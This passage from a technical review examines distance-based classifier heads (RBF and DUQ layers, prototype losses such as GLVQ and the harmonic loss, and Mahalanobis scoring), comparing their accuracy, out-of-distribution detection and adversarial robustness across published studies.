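The first term pulls the features towards the correct centroid, and its slope with respect to D_y is 1 however large D_y is. The second term pushes the features away from each wrong centroid until their distance from it reaches the margin λ. It also rules out the collapsed solution in which all distances are zero, because each wrong class would then add λ to the loss.

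To reject unfamiliar inputs, the network compares the smallest D_k with a threshold. For a smoothed version of the loss, the formulas give a natural threshold of about λ/2 when λ is large. With this threshold, accuracy on the MNIST test digits stayed around 98%, counting rejected digits as errors.

All the image experiments used MNIST. Without rejection, the best networks, which used p = 1 and matrices with two columns, reached 99.23% accuracy. The same small network with a softmax reached 99.06%, or 17 fewer correct images out of 10,000. No version with p = 2 beat the softmax, and accuracy with LeNet-5's loss fell as low as 88.13% in one configuration. The new losses are clearly easier to train with than LeNet-5's, but their advantage over a softmax is too small to mean much.

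The paper also tests its networks against attacks that make small deliberate changes to 100 test digits, trying to get each digit classified as each of the nine others. A simple one-step attack succeeded for 1.80 targets per digit on the softmax network and 0.79 on the RBF network, with the threshold set for 98% accuracy. A stronger iterative attack succeeded for only 1.03 targets per digit on the softmax network but 3.93 on the RBF network, though it had to change the RBF network's images more. Adding noise to the training images lowered the RBF figure to 0.76. A stricter threshold without the noise lowered it only to 1.09, still slightly above the softmax network. The paper describes RBF networks as much more resistant, but for the iterative attack this holds only when the training images contain noise.

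### The DUQ layer

Van Amersfoort and colleagues tackled harder images in 2020 with deterministic uncertainty quantification, or DUQ. It keeps an ordinary convolutional network as its feature extractor and replaces the linear layer and softmax with the score from the previous section:

s_k = exp(−‖W_k f − μ_k‖² / 2nσ²).

The predicted class is the one with the highest score. For CIFAR-10, f has 512 entries, as does each centroid μ_k (n = 512), and σ is 0.1. With this σ, the score is 0.607 when the root-mean-square difference between the entries of W_k f and μ_k is 0.1, and 0.135 when it is 0.2.

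Without the class matrices W_k, an example's features would have to match its class centroid in every direction, so training would push the extractor to discard any variation within a class. Van Amersfoort and colleagues include the matrices partly to reduce that pressure.

The drawback is that movement in the null space of W_k (the directions it maps to zero) does not affect the score of class k. If the centroid has fewer entries than the feature vector, W_k must have such directions. A square W_k may have none, but it can still shrink some directions almost to zero. If it shrinks a direction by a factor of 100, the features have to move 100 times as far along it to lower the score by the same amount.

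The matrices make the layer large. Each class's matrix has 512 × 512 = 262,144 weights, so ten classes need 2.6 million, compared with 5,120 for a linear layer on the same features. With 1,000 classes, the matrices would have 262 million weights, more than twenty times as many as the ResNet-18 that supplies the features.

DUQ also needs a gradient penalty, an extra term in the loss that keeps the scores sensitive to changes in the input.

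### A gradient that survives a score near zero

DUQ treats classification as a set of yes-or-no questions, one for each class, and adds up their binary cross-entropies:

L = −Σ_k [y_k log s_k + (1 − y_k) log(1 − s_k)],

where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Nothing in this loss divides the scores by their sum, so the network can learn to give a low score to every class.

The logarithm also solves the saturation problem. Write D = ‖W_k f − μ_k‖² / n for the mean squared distance to the correct centroid, so that s_k = exp(−D / 2σ²). The correct class then contributes

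−log s_k = D / 2σ².

The logarithm in the loss cancels the exponential in the score, so the slope with respect to D is 1/(2σ²). For σ = 0.1 this is 50, whether the score is 0.9 or 10⁻¹¹. The gradient with respect to the vector W_k f is (W_k f − μ_k) / (nσ²), so the pull towards the centroid gets stronger with distance.

With a squared-error loss on the score, (1 − s_k)², the slope with respect to D is (1 − s_k)s_k / σ², which contains the score as a factor. An example that starts with D = 0.5 has a score of exp(−25), or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, so the slope is 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ instead of 50. Training would barely move this example, although examples with such low scores need to move the most.

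For a wrong class, the slope is −(1/2σ²) × s_k / (1 − s_k). With σ = 0.1, this is −450 at a score of 0.9, −50 at 0.5 and about −0.5 at 0.01. The loss therefore pushes features strongly away from a nearby wrong centroid, and the push weakens as they move away.

The cancellation is exact in algebra, but rounding can make it fail in a program. In 32-bit arithmetic with σ = 0.1, exp(−D/2σ²) rounds to zero once D passes about 2.1, and its logarithm is then unusable. Working directly with the log of the score avoids this. Khanna and colleagues do so in their RBF network for numerical stability.

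Binary cross-entropy also pushes each score on familiar data toward the fraction of examples that belong to its class. If a fraction q of the training examples at some point belong to class k, the expected loss there is −q log s_k − (1 − q) log(1 − s_k), which is smallest at s_k = q. Where two classes overlap evenly, both scores should settle near 0.5. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained DUQ on two overlapping Gaussian clouds, and its confidence dropped in the overlap. The loss has no such term away from the training data, so any fall in the score there has to come from the distances.

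### Centroids as moving averages

DUQ does not train its centroids by gradient descent. Each one is a running average of the vectors W_k f for examples of its class, a method that Aäron van den Oord and colleagues had introduced for networks that compress data into a fixed set of codes. Training proceeds in minibatches, small groups of examples. After each minibatch, DUQ updates a running count N_k and a running sum M_k:

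N_k ← γN_k + (1 − γ)c_k,

M_k ← γM_k + (1 − γ) Σ_i W_k f(x_i),

μ_k = M_k / N_k.

Here c_k is the number of class-k examples in the minibatch, the sum runs over those examples, and γ is usually between 0.99 and 0.999.

For example, suppose N_k is 10, one entry of the centroid is 1.0 and γ is 0.99. A minibatch contains ten examples of the class, and their average value for that entry is 2.0. The count stays at 10, the sum goes from 10 to 9.9 + 0.2 = 10.1, and the entry moves to 1.01. If the minibatch has no examples of the class, the count and the sum shrink by the same factor and the entry stays at 1.0.

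This addresses the instability because the features can change quickly while the centroids follow slowly, so the target hardly moves from one step to the next. Van Amersfoort and colleagues report that training then depends little on where the centroids start.

They also state that, if the network's weights stayed fixed, the update would lead to the centroids that minimise the loss, which is only approximately right. An average minimises the total squared distance to the examples of its own class, which is the part of the loss that pulls examples towards their own centroid. The part that pushes examples away from other centroids also depends on μ_k, because examples of other classes have a score for class k. The average is close to the centroid that minimises the full loss once those scores are near zero.

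Training can also be unstable because the loss always gets smaller when the classes move farther apart. Suppose every example of two classes sits exactly on its own centroid, so the correct class adds nothing to the loss. The wrong class then adds −log(1 − s). With σ = 0.1, this term is 0.086 at a mean squared distance of 0.05, 0.0068 at 0.1 and 0.000045 at 0.2, but it never reaches zero. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that the centroids kept drifting outward. They stopped this with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the feature extractor's weights. At some point, moving the classes farther apart increases this penalty by more than it reduces the loss.

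The width σ has to be chosen separately. They tried values up to 1 and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy, which was 0.1 on both of their main datasets. They acknowledge that this width may not be the best for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

### What DUQ achieved in 2020

Van Amersfoort and colleagues mainly compared their method with deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks trained from different random starts. They trained one set of models on FashionMNIST, small pictures of clothing, and another on CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar inputs were MNIST digits for the first set and SVHN house numbers for the second. The table gives the AUROC for each pair.

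| Method | FashionMNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| One softmax network | 0.843 | 0.906 |
| Ensemble of five softmax networks | 0.861 | 0.933 |
| DUQ | 0.955 | 0.927 |
| Likelihood ratio (generative model) | 0.994 | 0.930 |

DUQ did much better than the ensemble at distinguishing images of clothing from images of digits. A Mahalanobis detector scored 0.942 in earlier work by other researchers, but they used a different network, so the small gap between its score and DUQ's is not informative. The DUQ result also relied on a third dataset, images of letters, to choose the strength of the gradient penalty.

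On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's lead of 0.006 is smaller than the variation between training runs, which was 0.013 for DUQ and 0.008 for the ensemble. Larger ensembles scored slightly higher, with 0.942 for fifteen networks. DUQ scored 0.021 higher than a single softmax network, which is the more relevant comparison for the output layer.

DUQ's accuracy was close to that of a softmax network. Both reached 92.4% on FashionMNIST, and on CIFAR-10 DUQ reached 94.2% against 94.1% for the softmax. These DUQ networks were trained without the gradient penalty. The CIFAR-10 network behind the 0.927 in the table was trained with it and reached 93.2%. The five-network ensembles were more accurate, at 93.6% on FashionMNIST and 95.2% on CIFAR-10.

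DUQ saves time over a five-network ensemble mainly at prediction, where it was about four times as fast. It took about 25% longer than a single softmax network to classify an input. Training with the penalty took 103 seconds per pass through the data on one graphics card, compared with 105 for five softmax networks. Without the penalty it took 27 seconds, compared with 21 for one softmax network, so the RBF layer itself adds little training time with ten classes.

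### Later re-implementations

DUQ remains a standard example of estimating uncertainty with a single network. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, presents it as one of two methods that use the feature space and notes that both require changes to the model. Someone with a trained softmax classifier therefore can't add a DUQ layer without training again.

Independent results have been weaker than the original ones. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) trained DUQ on CIFAR-10, with the original settings for the layer, in the large benchmark that accompanies their software library *probly*. DUQ's AUROC, averaged over three runs, was 0.857 on near OOD images and 0.902 on far ones. A plain softmax network scored 0.872 and 0.912, and an ensemble of ten networks scored 0.901 and 0.928. The gap between DUQ and the softmax network is within the variation between runs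 on far images, but several times larger than that variation on near images.

This does not directly contradict the 2020 result, since the far group includes textures, scenery and digits as well as house numbers, and training took 200 passes through the data instead of 75. But DUQ's advantage over a softmax does not carry over to this broader set of tests. Gillis and Trappenberg repeat a general caution from Janis Postels and colleagues, who found that uncertainty estimates from single deterministic networks depend on the architecture and training choices.

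Hofman and colleagues also tested active learning, which uses the model's uncertainty to choose which examples a person should label next. They averaged test accuracy over successive rounds of labelling. On CIFAR-10, DUQ scored 0.824, compared with 0.794 for a softmax network trained on randomly chosen images and 0.843 for the ensemble. On a 26-class dataset of capital letters described by a few numerical features, DUQ scored only 0.202, while the softmax network trained on randomly chosen examples scored 0.934.

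A gap that large can't come from a poor choice of examples alone, so DUQ must have failed to learn the task. Three other methods in the benchmark also scored below 0.3 on the letters, which suggests that settings carried over from other tasks may be part of the cause. On a five-class dataset of the same kind, DUQ scored 0.803, while choosing examples at random scored 0.875.

### Scaling to a thousand classes

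ImageNet, with its thousand classes, has been harder still. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, re-implemented nineteen methods and reported ImageNet results for all except DUQ, which had memory and stability problems there. The class matrices probably account for much of the memory problem. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features, so with centroids of 512 entries, the matrices for 1,000 classes would contain just over a billion weights, which take up about 4 gigabytes at four bytes each, before counting the gradients. Hofman and colleagues also leave DUQ out of their ImageNet results.

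*A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) traces the difficulty to the loss, which ties the number of centroids to the number of classes. This makes DUQ awkward for large label sets and for regression, which has no classes to attach centroids to.

Khanna and colleagues got an RBF classifier to work with 1,000 classes by keeping the feature extractor fixed. They trained a stack of four or five RBF layers on features from large pretrained image models. Each layer compares its input with a set of centroids and outputs a weighted sum of the kernel values. The last layer has one centroid per class and, like DUQ, uses a separate binary cross-entropy for each class. K-means on the first minibatch sets the initial centroids and widths, much as in the recipe from the 1980s.

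Stacking the layers created a new failure. An input far from every centroid in one layer has kernel values near zero, so the next layer receives a vector close to zero. The network learned to place centroids near every class but one, let the remaining class map to zero, and put a centroid at zero in a later layer to recognise it. It classified the training data correctly, but it also assigned every remote input to the remaining class with high confidence.

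Their remedy is a running factor that starts at 1. Each layer multiplies this factor by its largest kernel value, and the result scales down the next layer's outputs. A small recovery constant, such as 1.05, keeps the factor from shrinking too fast for familiar inputs. In the simplest version, if the largest kernel value in the first of four layers is 0.1, no final score can exceed 0.1 × 1.05³, or about 0.116.

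This also failed, because the network learned one extremely wide kernel in each layer that was close to 1 for any input. Khanna and colleagues therefore reduced each kernel's height as its width increased, as in a Gaussian density. The repeated multiplication still causes vanishing gradients in deeper stacks, which is one reason they use the RBF layers only on top of a pretrained network.

The table shows their ImageNet results with features from DINOv2, a model that Meta trained on a large image collection without class labels.

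| Method on the same features | Accuracy | Near AUROC | Far AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 77.9% | 0.678 | 0.730 |
| Stacked RBF layers | 78.6% | 0.788 | 0.926 |
| Relative Mahalanobis score | 77.9% | 0.838 | 0.963 |

The RBF layers detected unfamiliar images much better than softmax confidence did, at about the same accuracy, except on CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell from 87.6% to 85.3%. The relative Mahalanobis score, which needs no RBF layers, beat them in 14 of the 16 comparisons that Khanna and colleagues ran across four datasets and two pretrained models.

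Because the feature extractor stayed fixed, these results also provide little evidence about DUQ's original problem of training the features and centroids together. They do suggest that the RBF layers work for reasons other than depth. On CIFAR-10, with features from another pretrained model, going from one RBF layer to four improved detection only slightly, while adding ordinary ReLU layers before a softmax made it worse.

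## What changes when a network learns prototypes instead of linear weights?

A layer that stores one centroid per class and picks the nearest by Euclidean distance has the same kind of flat boundaries as a linear layer, because it ranks classes by squared distance and the quadratic term in the input is the same for every class. Learning the centroids, which most of this literature calls prototypes, therefore does not let the output layer separate classes that a linear layer could not. Any benefit must come from where training places the prototypes and what features the extractor learns with them.

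### Averages of a few examples

Prototypical networks, the few-shot method of Snell and colleagues, compute each class's prototype by averaging the features of its available examples. They have no stored class vectors to train, so all the learning happens in the feature extractor.

The network trains on many small classification problems, called episodes, that resemble the later task. Each episode picks a few classes at random and draws some support examples and some query examples from each. The extractor maps every example to a feature vector, and the average of a class's support vectors is its prototype. The network then classifies each query with a softmax of its negative squared distances to the prototypes. The loss is the average of −log p_y over the queries, where y is a query's correct class. The gradient flows through both the prototypes and the query vectors, so each update adjusts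 how the extractor maps support and query examples. After training, adding a new class takes a few labelled examples and no further training.

Averages of very few examples are noisy. Suppose class A has examples with features 1 and 3, and class B has examples with features −1 and −3. The full averages are 2 and −2, so the boundary is at 0. If we draw one support example per class, we might get 3 and −1. The boundary then moves to 1, where the other example of class A lies.

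### Vectors moved by a margin rule

Learning vector quantization (LVQ), which Teuvo Kohonen developed, adjusts its stored prototypes one example at a time. The basic version finds the prototype nearest to the example and moves it a small step towards the example if their classes match, or a small step away if they don't.

This rule is a heuristic that does not come from minimising a loss. Atsushi Sato and Keiji Yamada supplied a loss in 1995 with generalised LVQ, or GLVQ. Let d⁺ be the distance from an example to the nearest prototype of its own class, and d⁻ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. GLVQ minimises

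L = Σ φ(r), with r = [(d⁺)² − (d⁻)²] / [(d⁺)² + (d⁻)²],

where the sum runs over the training examples and φ is an increasing function such as the sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−r)). The ratio r lies between −1 and 1, and it is negative exactly when the nearest prototype has the right class.

Gradient descent on this loss moves the correct prototype towards the example and the wrong one away from it. Differentiating r shows that the pull is d⁻/d⁺ times as strong as the push. If d⁺ = 1 and d⁻ = 3, then r = −0.8 and the pull is three times as strong as the push. If the distances are swapped, the example is misclassified and the push is three times as strong as the pull. Without the denominator, the loss could fall without limit as the prototypes moved apart, whereas doubling every distance leaves r unchanged.

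### The harmonic loss

Baek and colleagues train their prototypes by ordinary gradient descent, together with the rest of the network. Their probabilities are p_k = d_k⁻ⁿ / Σ_j d_j⁻ⁿ, and the harmonic loss for an example of class y is

−log p_y = log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} (d_y / d_j)ⁿ).

The harmonic loss is closely related to GLVQ. With two classes, one prototype each and n = 2, the harmonic probability of the correct class is exactly (1 − r)/2, where r is GLVQ's relative distance difference, so distances of 1 to the correct prototype and 3 to the wrong one give 0.9. The main difference is that GLVQ uses only the nearest wrong prototype, while the harmonic loss sums over all the wrong classes. The logarithm also makes the harmonic loss penalize confident mistakes much more heavily.

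The harmonic loss is zero when the features lie exactly on the correct prototype (d_y = 0). The usual cross-entropy loss for a linear layer is log(1 + Σ exp(−lead)), where each lead is the correct logit minus another logit. This loss is above zero for any finite leads. Once the layer classifies an example correctly, multiplying all weights and biases by a constant above 1 increases every lead and lowers the loss, so training keeps pushing the weights to grow. With two classes and a lead of 2, the loss is 0.127. Doubling the weights and biases cuts it to 0.018, and multiplying them by ten cuts it to 2 × 10⁻⁹.

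The harmonic loss depends only on ratios of distances, so scaling the features and prototypes together leaves it unchanged. Baek and colleagues trained a harmonic layer and a linear layer on two fixed points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), each in its own class. The harmonic layer's weights levelled off, while the linear layer's kept growing.

In real data, the examples of a class have different features, so one prototype cannot match them all. The best prototypes are still finite, provided some prototypes do better than guessing. If all the prototypes move off to infinity, every input gets nearly the same class probabilities, so with K equally common classes the average loss cannot fall below log K, the loss from guessing. If only some of the prototypes move off, the loss on the examples of those classes grows without limit. Miller-Golub and colleagues also offer a proof that the best prototypes are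 finite, but it has a gap, because it rescales features and prototypes together while treating the features as fixed.

Features can still end up far from their prototypes when the optimum is finite. Baek and colleagues use an exponent of 28 for a language model. With that exponent, suppose the prototypes of 50,000 wrong tokens all lie at the same distance from the features. If the correct token's prototype is at 60% of that distance, the token already gets a probability of 0.97, and moving closer can add at most 0.03. The claim that the weights are class centres is therefore much safer for small exponents than for large ones.

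### What the harmonic loss achieved

Baek and colleagues trained small networks on five tasks with exact rules, such as adding two numbers modulo 31 or completing a parallelogram on a 5 × 5 grid. They then examined the embeddings, the learned vectors that represent each number or grid point. On the grid task, two directions captured all the variation in the harmonic networks' embeddings, matching the grid's two dimensions.

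In modular addition, the harmonic embeddings formed a circle. A standard network without weight decay often failed to generalise on this task. With strong weight decay it generalised, but only long after training accuracy was high, a delay known as grokking. The harmonic network's training and test accuracy mostly rose together. The plot of these delays leaves out runs that never reached 90% accuracy, so it gives little information about how often each method fails. Miller-Golub and colleagues reproduced the main result. In their runs, two directions explained about 20–30% of the variation under cross-entropy and nearly 100% under the harmonic loss.

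On handwritten digits, a single layer from 784 pixels to ten classes scored 92.49% with the harmonic loss and 92.50% with cross-entropy. The close match makes sense because both layers draw flat boundaries. The harmonic weights looked like pictures of the digits, with values near zero around the blank edges. A linear layer's weights need not be near zero there, because a weight on a pixel that is always zero never affects the output. In the harmonic layer, any nonzero weight on such a pixel adds to the distance d_k.

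The largest test used GPT-2 small, a language model with 128 million parameters, trained for 10,000 steps on web text. The final validation loss was 3.146 with the harmonic loss and 3.159 with cross-entropy. The harmonic model used a learning rate ten times as high, so a gap this small can't be attributed to the loss function.

If the past tense were a constant shift, pairs such as jump–jumped and fasten–fastened would form parallelograms. The harmonic model came closer to this pattern on all twelve relations tested. The test uses only two of the 768 dimensions, so it is weak evidence that the language model is more interpretable.

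### Replacing the Euclidean distance

Miller-Golub and colleagues tried eight other distances on five image datasets and several language models. The table shows test accuracy for the distances that did best overall. Bray–Curtis distance, used here in a normalised version, is the sum of the absolute differences divided by the sum of the absolute values. For cosine distance, the table gives the better of two implementations where the paper lists both.

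| Network and dataset | Linear | Euclidean | Cosine | Bray–Curtis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 84.3% | 91.9% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 69.8% | 70.6% | 73.6% | 65.5% |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 62.8% | 65.0% | 65.8% | 66.0% |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-100 | 38.0% | 24.1% | 26.0% | 32.3% |
| Fully connected network, CIFAR-100 | 26.2% | 11.9% | 12.4% | 22.6% |

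The gain of about eight points in the first row was measured against a weak baseline of 84.3%. The softmax network that van Amersfoort and colleagues trained on the same dataset reached 94.1%. On CIFAR-100, cosine distance beat the linear layer by almost four points. In a separate set of runs, however, a linear layer with focal loss, which gives easy examples less weight, reached 73.5%, while cosine distance reached 73.8%.

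With 100 classes and a smaller network, all these distances did worse than the linear layer, often by a wide margin. This may be because the study fixed the exponent at 1. With that exponent, if the 99 wrong prototypes are equally distant, the correct one must be about 890 times closer to get a probability of 0.9. The rule that Baek and colleagues recommend gives an exponent of 16 for 256 features, and the correct prototype then needs to be only 1.5 times closer.

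It is unclear which formula the paper used, because the main text defines harmonic probabilities but the appendix describes layers that pass negative distances to a softmax. The softmax version would be the formula of Macêdo and colleagues, which has a different optimum and different limits far from the data.

Across 16 combinations of dataset and network, cosine distance had a median gain over Euclidean distance of at most 0.16 points, well within chance, although according to the abstract it consistently improves accuracy. No distance was significantly better than Euclidean. Eleven variants were significantly worse at the 5% level, but none were after correcting for the number of tests. Manhattan distance lost a median of 4.9 points. One version of Mahalanobis distance lost 64.8 points while another gained 0.04, so the implementation can matter more than the choice of distance.

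Training ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 emitted 88 grams of CO₂ with a linear layer, 73 with the better cosine version and 139 with the better Mahalanobis version, which was also seven percentage points less accurate than the linear layer. Across all 16 combinations, emissions did not differ significantly between cosine and Euclidean distance.

For language models, the main text favours cosine distance for its training stability and perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text), except on a Qwen-style model, where no distance gave a good trade-off. It also says cosine layers caused no more emissions than linear ones, but the appendix reports that every distance increased emissions per 1,000 steps. Both can be true only if the cosine layers needed fewer steps.

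The study treats Minkowski distance with p = 2 and Euclidean distance as separate options, although they are mathematically identical. On the Qwen-style model, Minkowski had the best perplexity and Euclidean the best stability. The differences between them must come from the implementation or from chance, and the advantages of cosine distance may be no larger.

### How far can an input move before the class changes?

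Prototypes also lead to a simple guarantee against small changes in the input. It needs a limit on how much the feature extractor stretches distances. An extractor is L-Lipschitz if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for all inputs x and x′. Suppose the nearest prototype to f(x) is closer than the second nearest by a margin m, and the input then changes by less than m/(2L). The features move by less than m/2. By the triangle inequality, the distance to the nearest prototype grows by less than m/2, and the distance to every other prototype shrinks by less than m/2. The gap of m therefore cannot close, and the predicted class stays the same.

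For example, if the two distances are 2 and 5 and L = 2, then m = 3 and no change smaller than 0.75 can alter the class. The bound is conservative because the distance from the features to the boundary equals m/2 only when the features lie on the line segment between the two prototypes, and is larger everywhere else.

To increase the radius, training has to reduce L relative to the gaps between classes. If the extractor halves all its features and the prototypes shrink with them, L and m both halve and the radius stays the same.

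*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* tries to do this with an extra term in the loss. For each training image x_i, it adds Gaussian noise to make a neighbour y_i and penalises any stretching beyond a target L:

Σ_i max(0, ‖f(x_i) − f(y_i)‖² − L²‖x_i − y_i‖²).

The paper trains small convolutional networks with and without this term, using L = 0.032, and then freezes them. It compares three output layers on each frozen network: the linear layer from training, a linear support vector machine (SVM) fitted to separate classes with a wide margin, and GLVQ with one prototype per class. Each prototype is an image that passes through the extractor, so a person can look at it.

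The table below shows the results for GLVQ. Imagenette is a set of ten easy ImageNet classes. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change to an input that alters its predicted class, and the attack distance is the average size of the changes it found. The last column gives the share of sampled pairs that still broke the limit at the end of training.

| Dataset | Accuracy without the term | Accuracy with it | Attack distance without | Attack distance with | Pairs over the limit |
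|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8% | 98.1% | 1.57 | 2.93 | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.2% | 76.5% | 0.194 | 0.194 | 95% |
| Imagenette | 76.4% | 67.2% | 0.387 | 0.414 | 55% |

The method works on digits. Against projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small steps, the combined model kept about 53% accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the same attack, every network trained without the extra term fell to almost zero. On CIFAR-10, the term lowered accuracy by 2.7 points and did not change the attack distance, although it helped against attacks that limit the change per pixel. On Imagenette, it lowered accuracy by nine points, and the gain in robustness was within the variation between runs.

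None of these figures is a guarantee, as the paper acknowledges. The bound requires the limit to hold in every direction around an input, but training checks only random directions. Among thousands of directions, a random one will rarely be close to the one the network stretches most, which is the one an attacker looks for.

A linear softmax layer has a margin comparable to that of a prototype layer, although the paper argues that it doesn't and attributes much of the robustness to the prototypes. In a linear layer, the features lie at a distance of (z_k − z_j) / ‖w_k − w_j‖ from the boundary between classes k and j, and dividing this distance by L gives a safe radius in the same way. With one prototype per class, all three output layers have flat boundaries in the same feature space and differ only in where those boundaries lie.

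Even without the extra term, GLVQ still had a larger attack distance on MNIST than the linear layer, 1.57 against 0.91. Better placement may explain this, but the attacks may also have been less effective against GLVQ, since the two gradient attacks used the GLVQ loss for prototypes and cross-entropy for the other layers. The choice of loss can greatly affect the measured robustness. In preliminary runs, the researchers mistakenly included the Lipschitz term in the loss under attack, which made the network look far more robust than it was. Attacking both the GLVQ layer and its equivalent linear layer would help to separate the two explanations.

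### Do ordinary weights already act as prototypes?

If linear weights already resemble class centres, learning prototypes explicitly should change little. Méndez, Confalonieri and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) tested this in *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes*, using five image networks trained on the 21,841 classes of ImageNet-21K. They classified images by the cosine between the features and the weight vectors for the thousand standard ImageNet classes, ignoring biases and vector lengths. Accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 1.0 points, for example from 83.3% to 82.7% for a ConvNeXt network.

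So the direction of a weight vector holds nearly everything the classifier needs. This does not prove that the vector points at the class mean. Neural collapse theory predicts that it will after long training to zero error, with balanced classes and no more classes than features, but Méndez and colleagues point out that large-scale training does not meet these conditions.

One experiment suggests that a network's weight vectors differ from its class averages. It compared which classes are neighbours in an image network with which class names are neighbours in a text model. The weight vectors matched the text model better than averages of up to 50 images per class did. Noise in the averages could explain some of that gap, but there would be no gap if the weight vectors and averages were identical.

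*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared class means with linear layers. Tabular foundation models take labelled rows of data and predict the labels of further rows without extra training. The table gives average accuracy over 49 datasets for three such models, first as released and then with a simple classifier on their internal features.

| Model | As released | Linear layer | Nearest class mean |
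|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 0.864 | 0.859 | 0.854 |
| Mitra | 0.860 | 0.776 | 0.769 |
| TabPFNv2 | 0.854 | 0.617 | 0.523 |

In the first two models, class means come within a point of a trained linear layer. TabICLv2 behaves almost like a prototypical network, although that rule is not built into it. In TabPFNv2, class means do nine points worse than a linear layer, and both fall far short of the full model, which acts more like a weighted vote among similar rows. Class means are therefore a good substitute only when the network's features suit them.

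The broadest evidence comes from *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2026), which covers 36 networks for images, sound and text. The paper reports that a classifier built from class means closely tracks a trained linear layer. On ImageNet, it reached 85.5% with features from DINOv3, a large image model. But the classifier scores each class by the dot product with its mean, rescaled to length one, rather than by distance. This makes it a linear layer without biases, so the result shows that class means make good linear weights, not that features lie close to those means.

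Images often lie far from their class mean. For DINOv3, the typical distance was about 1.5 times the length of the mean vector. The direction of this spread matters more than its size. When Avidan and colleagues randomly rotated each class's spread around its mean, keeping the size the same, accuracy rose from 85.5% to 100%. The original spread runs partly towards a few similar classes, so leopards, for instance, vary in the direction of jaguars and cheetahs. After a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, almost none of the spread points towards those classes. Plain Euclidean distance treats all directions alike, so it cannot discount the ones in which a class naturally varies.

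## How does Mahalanobis scoring add distances to a classifier that is already trained?

Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to directions in which the features vary widely, because it rescales each direction by its variance. Unlike an RBF layer or learned prototypes, it needs no training of its own. In 2018, Lee and colleagues fitted it to the features of ordinary softmax classifiers without changing the networks' weights.

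### Fitting Gaussians to features

The fitting procedure is Gaussian discriminant analysis, a classical method that models each class as a Gaussian cloud of points. For a trained network, the points are feature vectors:

1. Run each of the N training examples through the feature extractor once and store its features f_i.
2. Average the features of each class k to get its centroid μ_k.
3. Subtract from every feature vector the centroid of its own class, and combine the differences into one covariance matrix: S = (1/N) Σ_i (f_i − μ_{y_i})(f_i − μ_{y_i})ᵀ, where y_i is the class of example i.
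4. For a new input, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance m_k to each centroid. The smallest one gives both the predicted class and, with a minus sign, the confidence.

All the classes share S, partly to save parameters, as lecture slides from the University of Toronto explain. With 512 features, S has 131,328 distinct entries. Separate matrices for ten classes would have 1.3 million in total, and each matrix would have to be estimated from a tenth of the data.

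A small example shows how the result can differ from Euclidean distance. Suppose class A has four training examples with features (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so its centroid is (0, 0). Class B has the same pattern centered at (10, 0). The shared covariance matrix has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Within each class, the features have a variance of 9 along the rising diagonal, where both coordinates increase together, but only 1 along the falling diagonal.

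Two new inputs arrive, and both lie closer to A than to B.

| Features | Euclidean distance to A | Squared Mahalanobis distance to A |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 5.66 | 3.56 |
| (2, −2) | 2.83 | 8 |

The input at (2, −2) is 2.83 standard deviations from the centroid, in a direction where the training examples barely vary. Its squared Mahalanobis distance of 8 is unusual, since all eight training examples have a squared distance of exactly 2 from their own centroids. By Euclidean distance, (4, 4) is the outlier because it is twice as far from the centroid, but it is less than two standard deviations away because it lies along the diagonal on which the class is stretched out.

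The same calculation works in any number of dimensions. Let y_i be the deviation from the centroid along the i-th principal direction of S, and λ_i the variance in that direction. Then

m = Σ_i y_i² / λ_i.

For (4, 4) this is 32/9, and for (2, −2) it is 8/1. Mahalanobis distance is therefore Euclidean distance after dividing the coordinate along each principal direction by the standard deviation in that direction, which is called whitening.

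### Does a softmax imply Gaussian features?

Lee and colleagues justify the fit with the result described earlier, that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to a softmax over linear logits. A trained classifier ends in such a softmax, so they suggest that its features "might also follow" Gaussian distributions. The "might" is necessary because linear logits do not imply Gaussian classes.

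Lecture notes from Stanford use Poisson-distributed counts to show that linear log odds don't imply Gaussian classes with a shared variance. Suppose one class has an average count of 2, the other has an average of 8, and both are equally common. The log odds in favour of the second class at a count of x are x log 4 − 6, which is linear in x. But the counts are not Gaussian, and their variances are 2 and 8.

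The problem is not limited to this counterexample. A softmax gives the probability of each class given the features, and those probabilities are compatible with any overall distribution of features. They therefore contain no information about whether a feature vector is common or rare, which is the information an outlier detector needs.

Lee and colleagues support the Gaussian model by reporting that the nearest centroid by Mahalanobis distance predicts the class about as accurately as the softmax on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. But accuracy depends only on which centroid is nearest, so it does not test whether the density falls off as a Gaussian would. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, call the shared covariance implausible. They show a digit classifier with only two features, whose classes spread outward from the origin like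 spokes. Each class is stretched in a different direction, so no single covariance matrix fits them all.

### Adjusting the input, combining layers and adding classes

Lee and colleagues surround the plain score with two additions that improve detection. The first changes the input slightly before scoring it. With M(x) = −min_k m_k as the confidence, they compute

x̂ = x + ε sign(∇ₓM(x)),

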